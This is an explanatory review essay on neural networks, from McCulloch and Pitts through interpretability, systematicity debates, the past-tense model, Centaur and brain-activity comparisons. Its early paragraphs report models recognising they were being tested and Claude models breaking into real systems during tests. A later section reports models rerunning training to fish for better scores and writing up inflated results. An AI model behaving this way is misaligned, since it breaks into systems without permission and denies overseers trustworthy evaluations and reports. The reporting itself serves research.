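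A psychologist would recognise this design, but could not repeatedly return a person to the same moment, change one thing they know, and watch what they do. As in experiments on people, the subject may also guess what is going on. The group left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it too often recognised that the situation was simulated. They think that greater awareness of being tested may partly explain why a newer Claude model behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement came from this awareness and how much from better training. Researchers could try to settle the matter by suppressing the activity that represents "this is a test", as Lindsey and colleagues did with the activity for Texas, but they would first have to find it.

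Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good conduct may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not check this without details of how Anthropic trained the model. McCulloch and Pitts's remark that "for prognosis, history is never necessary" does not help here, because it concerns prediction and the question is how the disposition arose.

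The weights also do not record what a model has done since training ended, which fits McCulloch and Pitts's view that a net's present state does not generally reveal its past. Anthropic had every weight of its Claude models but still had to search transcripts to learn how they had behaved. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that after Claude models broke into real systems during some earlier tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first, smaller search had missed one incident. The larger one flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to examine more closely and found nothing else as serious.

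Such experience has changed what the researchers try to do. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team at Anthropic used to concentrate on understanding networks fully by breaking them into components. It now gives more weight to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction, and to work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change there a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams still study the insides of their models. One of Lindsey's reasons for urgency is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less.

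### Where the concepts come from

Explanation therefore needs concepts that the specification does not supply. An engineer uses the idea of a register to explain the wiring of the 6502. Lindsey and colleagues used "Texas" and "capital" to label Haiku's features. AISI asked whether the model would attack someone it had reason to think was real, using words that do not appear in a list of weights.

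The other possibility is that the concepts are there but the tools for finding them have been poor. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers gave up on single units too early. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's units. From preliminary checks of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of units have one main function, if a unit's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Many units that seemed to mix unrelated things had developed in steps, each building on the last. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

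If this holds up, the single unit is a better guide to meaning than the work on superposition suggested, and McCulloch's psychon is a little more plausible. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, though, and says the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". The two figures also come from different models and different tests, so comparing them overstates the improvement. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the work careful but points out that nobody outside the leading companies can say whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. testingthewaters also notes that the field set out to predict behaviour in situations no one had yet tried. A label based on the texts that have activated a unit so far may not be much use for such predictions.

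Other tools get candidate concepts from the network itself, so researchers don't have to guess in advance that "Texas" is worth looking for. One of them, the "Jacobian lens", measures how small changes in a middle layer would affect later activity, averages the result over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to translate the layer's activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, refined the lens by discarding the noisier measurements, and their version better reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

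Both conclusions may be right, about different parts of an explanation. Suppose someone had Haiku's weights but not the list matching token numbers to words. With good enough tools, they could discover that the network gets from one token to another in two steps, and that swapping the intermediate result changes the output in a regular way. They would then know the method, but they would not know that it had anything to do with Texas until they compared the token numbers with real text, which is not in the weights.

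## How much complex thinking simple units have produced

Researchers can explain only small parts of how a large network works, but they can observe what it achieves. Those achievements bear on another assumption of the 1943 programme, that enough simple parts with the right connections can produce complex thinking.

The assumption can mean that for any kind of thinking people do, some net of simple units could do it too, or that training can find such a net with a practical amount of data and time. McCulloch and Pitts's theorems support the first claim, at least for abilities with a finite specification, but not the second.

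### A net that exists but is hard to find

Suppose someone chooses k of 50 on-off inputs and wants a net that fires when an odd number of the chosen inputs are active. For this, k hidden units are enough. Each receives all the chosen inputs, and their thresholds run from 1 to k, so when m of the chosen inputs are active, the first m hidden units fire. The output unit gives the hidden units weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, so its total is 1 if m is odd and 0 if m is even. The whole net needs at most 51 units.

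Training a network to do this from examples is much harder. Any two different selections of inputs give the same answer in exactly half of all cases, so a network that has picked out 24 of 25 chosen inputs does no better than chance. Back-propagation works by following small improvements, and this task offers almost none. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed in 2017 that such training fails on this task even with only a few dozen inputs. Yet about 60 examples are nearly always enough to work out the selection by ordinary algebra, because each one is an equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

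So when training fails, that is weak evidence that no suitable net exists. When it succeeds, it settles both questions for that task.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn published the best-known early challenge to connectionism, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Connectionists model the mind as a network of simple units with adjustable weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older "classical" view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, as in a computer program.

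They did not deny that simple units can do a great deal. They accepted that networks can realize almost any mapping from inputs to outputs, though often only with very many units, and that a network can implement a classical symbol system. Their argument therefore leaves the claim about existence alone. They denied that units and weights are the right terms in which to explain thought. The argument has five steps:

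1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind must explain why it has to be so.
3. Symbols with parts explain it. Both thoughts contain the same three parts, and a mind that can arrange them one way can arrange them the other way.
4. Networks do not guarantee it. One can build a network that has only one of the two thoughts as easily as a network that has both.
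5. If someone designs a network to guarantee it, the network is only a way of implementing a symbol system, as transistors are a way of running a program.

The third step needs parts that contribute their own meaning. As *Connectionist Languages of Thought* explains, the content of "Mary loves John" must depend on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor".

Formal neurons illustrate the fourth step. If every thought has its own unit, a designer can include the unit for "John loves Mary" and leave out the one for "Mary loves John". With 100 people and 10 verbs, this scheme also needs 100,000 units. If every word has its own unit instead, the same three units fire for both thoughts, so the net cannot distinguish them. A net with one unit for each person as subject, another for each person as object, and one for each verb can represent all 100,000 thoughts with only 210 units. But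 formal neurons don't require a designer to build the net this way.

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrongly assumed connectionists did without structured representations, which several researchers had already put into networks. Kenneth Aizawa later argued that symbol systems don't guarantee systematicity either. A programmer can write rules that allow "John loves Mary" and forbid "Mary loves John." Aizawa's objection seems to me more damaging, because it gives the third step the same gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in networks.

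### Structure without separate symbols

Paul Smolensky replied in 1990 with a method that gives each word and each role a pattern of activity instead of a unit. In a small version, the patterns are pairs of numbers: John is (1, 1), Mary is (1, −1), "lover" is (1, 1) and "beloved" is (1, −1). To put John in the role of lover, the network multiplies each number for the role by each number for the person, which gives four products. It does the same for Mary as the beloved, then adds the two results:

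| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lover × John | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| beloved × Mary | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **John loves Mary** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| lover × Mary | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| beloved × John | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Mary loves John** | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

To find the lover, the network adds units 1 and 3, adds units 2 and 4, and halves both totals. For "John loves Mary", the totals are (2, 2), which halve to (1, 1), the pattern for John. For "Mary loves John", the result is (1, −1), the pattern for Mary. No single unit stands for John or for the lover, but the four units together distinguish the two thoughts.

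Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that John's pattern is not really present in the sum, so it cannot cause anything. That is unconvincing, since fixed weights are enough to recover the pattern from the sum and pass it on to later units. They also said, correctly, that a network need not use Smolensky's method. *Systematicity redux* argues that a network either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, in which case it offers no alternative to one. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists half a dozen networks proposed as answers, including Smolensky's, and finds it generally unclear whether they succeed.

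### A network trained to recombine

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave people and a network the same test. Each of 25 people studied 14 instructions in an invented language and the row of coloured circles that each instruction called for. One word might mean a red circle, for example, and another "do that three times". They then produced the circles for ten new instructions. They were exactly right in 80.7 per cent of cases, and in 72.5 per cent when the answer was longer than any they had studied. Many of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as giving every word exactly one circle.

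The network was a standard transformer with no parts designed specially for handling symbols. Lake and Baroni trained it on many small tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules, so it had to work out the meanings of the words from the examples in each task. They froze the weights before the test. The network from the best of ten training runs got everything right when it gave its most probable answers. When it drew its answers at random according to their probabilities, it was right 82.4 per cent of the time, and 77.8 per cent on the longer answers.

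The match with people is close partly because Lake and Baroni mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people made them. On two standard benchmarks, the method had an error rate below 1 per cent when new words appeared in familiar kinds of sentence, but it failed completely on longer outputs and on new, more complex sentence structures.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* reports a similar result with combinations of colours and animals. After training on many tasks, a network handled combinations that were missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when the examples were grouped in blocks than when mixed.

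These experiments refute the claim that ordinary networks can't be systematic, but not the fourth step of the argument. Without the special training, the same transformer was far worse at predicting people's answers, so the training made the network systematic and the architecture only allowed it. Whether that matters depends on the second step. If people are systematic because they grow up in a world where the same things turn up in many combinations, a theory of the mind does not need an architecture that guarantees systematicity. Lake and Baroni modelled adults' skills, not how people acquire them, so their experiments don't settle whether people become systematic in this way.

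Language models have sometimes been unsystematic in recalling facts. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of cases, but could name the celebrity, given the parent, in only 33 per cent. Models could use such a fact in either direction when it appeared in their input, so the problem was recalling facts from training, not representing the reversed sentence.

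### What networks do now

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its models of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which rules link pairs of unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Even when a puzzle is known to allow either nearly all of its rules to hold together or hardly any, it is NP-hard to tell which, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, as a result, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is also NP-hard for many optimization problems.

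Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper almost unreadable without AI help and called its central construction a "completely new bizarre code". The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Because the construction was new and surprised a specialist, it is hard to dismiss as a rearrangement of published text.

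The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the proof itself.

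This proof is less direct evidence of what a network can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude over months of repeated work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose which mathematical settings to search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

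More routine work gives a better idea of how reliable networks are. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. Without human hints, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access and 46 without it, for an average of less than three dollars each. The group had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found mistakes in the experts' solutions. Each model attempted the set only once, so small differences between scores mean little.

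The group calls these "turn-the-crank" problems because they extend a known result by known techniques, which makes some of them a practical test of recombination. One problem required a black hole calculation in four-dimensional spacetime, while the published version used five dimensions. Astra adapted the five-dimensional formulas correctly, but two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used them unchanged and got the problem wrong.

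### Where they still fall short

Networks have done less well at choosing what to work on. Chandra and colleagues say that current models are poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the original is too hard, and that the new problems these models propose tend to concern uninteresting details. The group admits that this is an impression and not a measurement.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more controlled test by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, the chips used for training. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after the group adjusted for how much its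 technique slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models reran nearly identical training until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data also failed to match it fully, so the difficulty was in carrying out ideas as well as having them. AISI's *Technical primer* describes a similar situation at AI companies at the end of November 2026, with models proposing and testing ideas in some projects while people still set the priorities and judge the results.

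As with the hidden selection of inputs, a net of simple units that can do such work might exist even though training has not found it. These failures are evidence only against the claim about training, and only against the methods used so far.

### How simple the units are

The proofs certainly came from machines made of simple parts. Language models run on chips built from logic gates, the same on-off elements that von Neumann described with McCulloch and Pitts's neurons. For mathematics of this kind, the claim about existence is therefore true of formal neurons, given enough of them and enough memory. But the same chips run spreadsheets, so this says little about whether the units of the network itself are simple. Those units differ from the ones of 1943 in several ways:

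| | Net of 1943 | Present language model |
|---|---|---|
| A unit's output | fires or does not | a graded number |
| Connections | exciting synapses and absolute inhibition | positive and negative weights |
| What sets them | a designer | training |
| Interaction between signals | through fixed connections | also through attention |
| Size | a few units in the published diagrams | billions of weights |
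| Examples needed | none | trillions of tokens of text |

Attention is the biggest departure because it multiplies activities by one another, whereas an ordinary unit multiplies each input by a fixed weight. Every position in the text produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To set how much one position takes from another, the network multiplies the first position's query by the second's key, entry by entry, and adds the products.

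Suppose that in "John loves Mary" the word "loves" has the query (2, 0), which matches a name before the verb. John's key is (1, 0) because he comes before the verb, and Mary's is (0, 1) because she comes after. The scores are 2 for John and 0 for Mary. The network raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, giving 7.39 and 1, and divides each result by their sum. So "loves" receives 88 per cent of John's value and 12 per cent of Mary's. In "Mary loves John" the keys are swapped, so the same weights give "loves" mostly Mary's value. Transformers use the same weights at every position, which makes it easier for them to treat the two sentences alike. Lake and Baroni point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not anticipate either feature in their arguments.

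Attention is more complicated than a formal neuron, but it can be built from formal neurons. Multiplying two on-off signals is the same as AND, and multiplying longer binary numbers takes only more ANDs and some addition. A table can supply the powers of e to any fixed precision. The designers of transformers still had to come up with this arrangement, so not all of the "right connections" came from training.

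The weights can be much cruder than usual. In 2016, Matthieu Courbariaux, Itay Hubara and colleagues trained networks in which both the weights and the activities of hidden units were either +1 or −1. These networks closely resemble the 1943 nets, and they misread only about 1 per cent of handwritten digits. In April 2025, researchers at Microsoft released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a language model with about two billion weights, nearly all of which are −1, 0 or 1. On standard tests it did about as well as leading open models of similar size with ordinary weights.

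In such a model, a weight of 1 means that a connection excites, −1 that it inhibits, and 0 that there is no connection. But the activities can still take 256 levels. The model is also small, so it does not show that a network with weights this crude could prove the Unique Games Conjecture.

Training these networks also requires more precise numbers than running them. The computer keeps a precise copy of every weight and rounds it only when it runs the network. For example, a weight of 0.45 rounds to 0, but after three corrections of 0.02 each, the precise copy reaches 0.51 and rounds to 1. If the computer had kept only the rounded value, each correction would have been rounded away and the connection would never have formed.

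## Artificial networks as theories of human thinking

A pocket calculator does long division better than people do, but psychologists learn nothing from it about how people divide. A network that proves theorems may likewise work nothing like a mathematician. To serve as a theory of human thinking, a network has to behave as people do, mistakes included, and psychologists have to be able to use it to explain why people behave that way. Researchers have made much more progress on the first requirement than on the second.

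### The past tense of English verbs

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a network that learned the past tense of English verbs. Children often say "came" at first, then "comed", and later "came" again. Psychologists took the error as evidence that children had discovered the rule "add -ed" and were applying it too widely. The network made similar errors, although nobody had given it a rule.

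Rumelhart and McClelland's network took the sound of a verb's stem as input and produced the sound of its past tense. They split each word into overlapping triples of sounds because the network had no other way to represent their order. If # marks the edge of a word, "help" becomes #he, hel, elp and lp#. They described the triples by features of their sounds, using 460 input units and 460 output units. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, giving 211,600 weights, with no hidden units. Each output unit turned on or off according to a threshold, with some randomness, and the network learned by the perceptron rule.

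Training began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes through these, Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 more verbs, of which 334 were regular. The network's performance on irregular verbs promptly fell, and it began to favour forms like "comed", because hundreds of regular verbs were strengthening the connections to "-ed". Its performance recovered with more training. It also produced the right form for about two-thirds of the regular verbs that were not in its training set.

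Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique in 1988. They traced the fall to the training schedule, in which the share of regular verbs jumped from 20 to 80 per cent between one pass and the next. Records of children's speech showed no such jump when the errors begin. They also found faults in the design:

- The triples cannot distinguish some words. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *algal* means "straight" and *algalgal* means "ramrod straight", but both contain exactly the triples #al, alg, lga, gal and al#.
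- The network received only sounds, so it had to treat "ring" and "wring" alike, although their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung".
- Some of its errors were unlike any child's. For "mail" it produced "membled".
- It could have learned to reverse the sounds of every word as easily as to copy them, yet no human language forms a tense that way.

The last fault is the most serious for a theory, because a network that can learn patterns people never use does not explain why people use the ones they do.

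Pinker later proposed a compromise in which people store irregular forms in a memory that works rather like a network and apply a rule to everything else. In 1992 Gary Marcus, Pinker and colleagues reported that children typically make the "comed" error in only about 2.5 per cent of their irregular past tenses. On Pinker's account, the rate is low because a remembered form usually blocks the rule.

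Later networks removed many of the faults. In the early 1990s Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman added hidden units and introduced new verbs gradually, and their network still made childlike errors. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell used a recurrent network, which reads sounds in order and so needs no triples. It learned nearly all its verbs and handled new regular ones well. A year later, Maria Corkery and colleagues trained the same kind of network repeatedly from different random starting weights and compared its past tenses for invented verbs with people's. The match varied between runs, and on average an older model made of explicit rules matched people better. So networks can learn the past tense without being given a rule, but it is still unclear whether people learn it in the same way.

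### One network for 160 experiments

Current ambitions are much broader. In July 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Centaur is a single network meant to predict what people do in any experiment that can be described in words. They started from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, and left those weights fixed. They then added new weights, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, and trained only these.

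The training data, Psych-101, came from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In some experiments people chose between slot machines with unknown payouts, and in others they remembered letters or picked the odd one out of three objects. The group turned each person's session into a text containing the instructions, what the person saw, each response and any feedback, and trained Centaur to predict the responses.

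The group trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment, then tested it on the rest and on experiments that were not in the training data. The score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64 per cent. The table converts all the scores in this way.

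| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines, a number absent from the training data | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions, a new subject | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur predicted new people's choices better than the specialised models did in all but one of the experiments where the group compared them. Some of its lead may come from how the group set up the comparison. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit such specialised models to each individual and then predict that person's remaining choices, so testing them on new people puts them at a disadvantage.

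The results also support treating ability and human likeness as separate questions. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested many language models on Psych-201, a larger collection with 208,021 participants. Models trained further to follow instructions or reason step by step predicted people's behavior slightly worse than their base models did, and the gap was wider in newer generations, possibly because this training rewards correct answers, while people often answer incorrectly.

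### Shortcuts and simulations

Several critics suspected that Centaur's predictions depended little on the experiments themselves. People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating the last response, and a model can use these patterns to predict choices without any information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur outperformed specialised models even when they removed the task from the text.

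Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did not follow the order, and it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not understand instructions. But the rest of the text included the person's earlier choices, which were not all "J", so a good model of that person should not have predicted "J" every time either. Their other conditions are better evidence for their conclusion. In one, they removed everything except the earlier choices, and Centaur still beat the specialised models in two of the four experiments, though it did worse than with the full text.

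Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on their own models, trained in the same way as Centaur. They kept the layout of the text and the person's choices but replaced the feedback and what the person saw with generic words. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had learned and left them performing below chance, so these models, at least, were using the content of the experiments. Oh and Gobet also found that models with 0.6 to 1 billion weights could match one with 70 billion on new people, though larger models kept a clear advantage on new experiments.

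Namazova and colleagues raised a more damaging objection. Most of Centaur's tests gave the model a real person's earlier choices before it predicted the next one. Suppose someone picks machine 1 for 55 trials and machine 2 for the next 45. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule is applied to its own previous choices instead of the person's, it never switches machines.

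The group therefore let Centaur play alone, feeding its own choices back to it. One machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 trials the two rates swapped. People usually change machines a few trials after such a swap. Centaur changed only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. In a second task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not reproduce this effect.

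Binz and colleagues had reported success on the second task because Centaur earned about as many points as people (54.12 against 52.78) and explored about as much. Both reports can be correct, since a model can match people's average score without changing its behaviour when people change theirs.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur for abilities no human has. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people commonly manage about seven, and that Bowers could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. The memory result is unsurprising, because a transformer has the whole list of digits in its input and does not have to remember it. But a theory of human memory should explain why people can recall only about seven.

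### The authors' answers and a smaller model

When Centaur appeared, Binz told Whalen, in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, that it "needs to be externally validated by the research community" and was probably the worst version there would ever be. Live Science asked the Centaur team about a later critical study for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no answer by publication. The team has mostly replied with new work. In the Psych-201 paper, they report that Centaur's extra training also improved its predictions on tasks outside its training data, which counts against the charge that it had only memorised patterns from familiar experiments.

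In October 2026, Binz and Schulz presented a very different model, CORE, in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. It has 452,608 adjustable numbers, and they built it from ideas that psychologists already use. Each of its six layers contains a memory, a table of connection strengths that starts empty for every participant. At each step, the old contents fade a little. The model then stores the difference between the input and the memory's prediction, linked to the current context. If the memory predicts 0.5 points from a machine that then gives 1, the error is 0.5. A learning rate of 0.2 then raises the prediction to 0.6. This is close to Hebb's rule, except that the model stores a prediction error instead of the input.

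CORE predicted new sessions better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. But CORE had an advantage, because it had trained on other participants in all 62, while Centaur had trained on the older, smaller collection. CORE's results were more impressive when Binz and Schulz had it simulate whole experiments on its own and checked whether the original findings appeared. It reproduced 50 of 67, but a single-layer version reproduced only 22. CORE did worst on language and social judgment, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory, and it missed some signs of planning ahead.

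Binz and Schulz admit that "CORE's principles are interpretable, but its computations are not". They can say that it stores prediction errors and forgets, and show that it does worse without either, but they cannot yet explain why training gave its many connections the strengths they have.

### Matching networks to brain recordings

Other researchers compare a network's internal activity with brain activity. They scan people's brains while showing them sentences or pictures, give the same material to a network, and record the activity of one of its layers. For each spot in the brain, they find the weighted sum of that layer's units that best matches the scanner's signal. They then test this sum on material they did not use to find it. The raw score is the correlation between predicted and measured signals, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

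Scanner signals are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, by measuring, for example, how well one person's recordings predict another's. They often divide a model's score by this ceiling, so a raw correlation of 0.3 with a ceiling of 0.5 becomes 0.6.

How well artificial networks predict brain activity depends heavily on the material. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models predicted nearly all the predictable variation in some brain recordings of people reading sentences. The 2025 Algonauts contest was much harder, because teams had to predict the brain activity of people watching kinds of films that were absent from the training data. The winning team's average raw correlation was 0.215, and the runner-up's was 0.210.

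Binz and colleagues also made such comparisons, although they had trained Centaur only on choices. Centaur's activity predicted brain activity better than Llama's did in 94 people playing a decision game. In people reading unrelated sentences, the extra training raised the correlation by only 0.007, and the margin of error around that increase almost included zero.

Very different networks often get similar scores, partly because the weighted sum is flexible. Suppose a spot in the brain responds with 3x + y, where x and y are two properties of a picture. One network has a unit for x and another for y, so the weights 3 and 1 reproduce the response exactly. A second network has one unit for x + y and another for x − y, so the weights 2 and 1 also reproduce it, since 2(x + y) + (x − y) = 3x + y. The two networks get equal scores, although no unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other.

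In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 vision networks and found that networks with quite different designs predicted brain activity almost equally well, while the pictures used in training made more difference. In 2023 Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung ran this kind of test with artificial networks of known design in place of the brain, and found that prediction scores did not reliably identify the right design.

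A high score can also come from something as trivial as when the scans were taken, because scans taken close together resemble each other. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed that a model containing only timing information can beat a language model if researchers mix neighbouring scans between the training and test sets. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues more generally that a network and a person may look alike inside because both are responding to the same task, even if they carry it out differently.

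*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argues that current networks account for almost no findings from the psychology of vision. Researchers who run public comparisons of networks with brains replied that studying one phenomenon at a time holds the field back, and that they can add the missing findings to their comparisons.

### Whether prediction should come first

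Bowers and colleagues (2025) write in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, "Successful prediction does not imply successful explanation". If Centaur predicted people perfectly, psychologists would have two systems that behave alike and would not know how either works. Centaur would be easier to study than a person, but large networks are still mostly unexplained too.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add that a theory must rule something out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall the longer one waits. But if people's memories did work that way, the same training would produce a Centaur that predicted it equally well. Binz and colleagues did show that the finished model is selective. In one set of games it predicted people's moves with 64 per cent accuracy and an artificial player's with only 35 per cent. But that selectivity came from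 the data, and different data would have changed it. Pinker and Prince made much the same complaint about reversed words.

The opposing view is that psychologists have asked too little of their theories. In 2017 Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued that the field's preference for explanation had produced many detailed theories of mental mechanisms that predict behaviour poorly. Binz and colleagues call a model that predicts behaviour in any domain an important step towards a unified theory, but do not claim that their model, Centaur, is already that theory. If a theory explains how people choose between two slot machines in a laboratory task but fails when a third is added, it is probably not a correct account of how people choose.

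Their best evidence is a case where prediction led to an explanation. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The group turned this into a formal model, which scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that also penalises complexity. Centaur scored 72.5, so people's choices were more predictable than the rule implied.

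The group then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule got wrong. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. Replacing the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average of both lowered the score to 71.7, as good as Centaur's, and the new rule can still be stated in one sentence. This was one simple task with fewer than 100 participants, but it supports Oh and Gobet's recommendation to use such networks to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and therefore how much a theory still has to explain.
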